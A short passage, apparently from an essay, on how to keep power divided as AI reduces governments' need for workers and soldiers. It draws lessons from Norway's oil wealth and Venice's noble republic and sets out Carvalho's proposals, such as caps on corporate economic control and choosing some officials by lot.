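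A third possibility is to divide power while governments still need people. Workers and soldiers have more bargaining power now than they would have once AI could replace them. Norway's experience with oil suggests that institutions can survive a new source of revenue if they are already strong when it arrives. Carvalho proposes limiting how much economic control any company can gain, and wants countries outside the United States to build their own AI systems.

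Dividing power among a few groups might not help everyone else, though. Venice's nobles stopped any one family from ruling, but they also shut most commoners out of the Great Council and the best trade. To avoid being shut out in the same way, people outside the elite would need a lasting share of control over the AI systems themselves. Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot from the whole population. Venice also drew lots, but only among its nobles.
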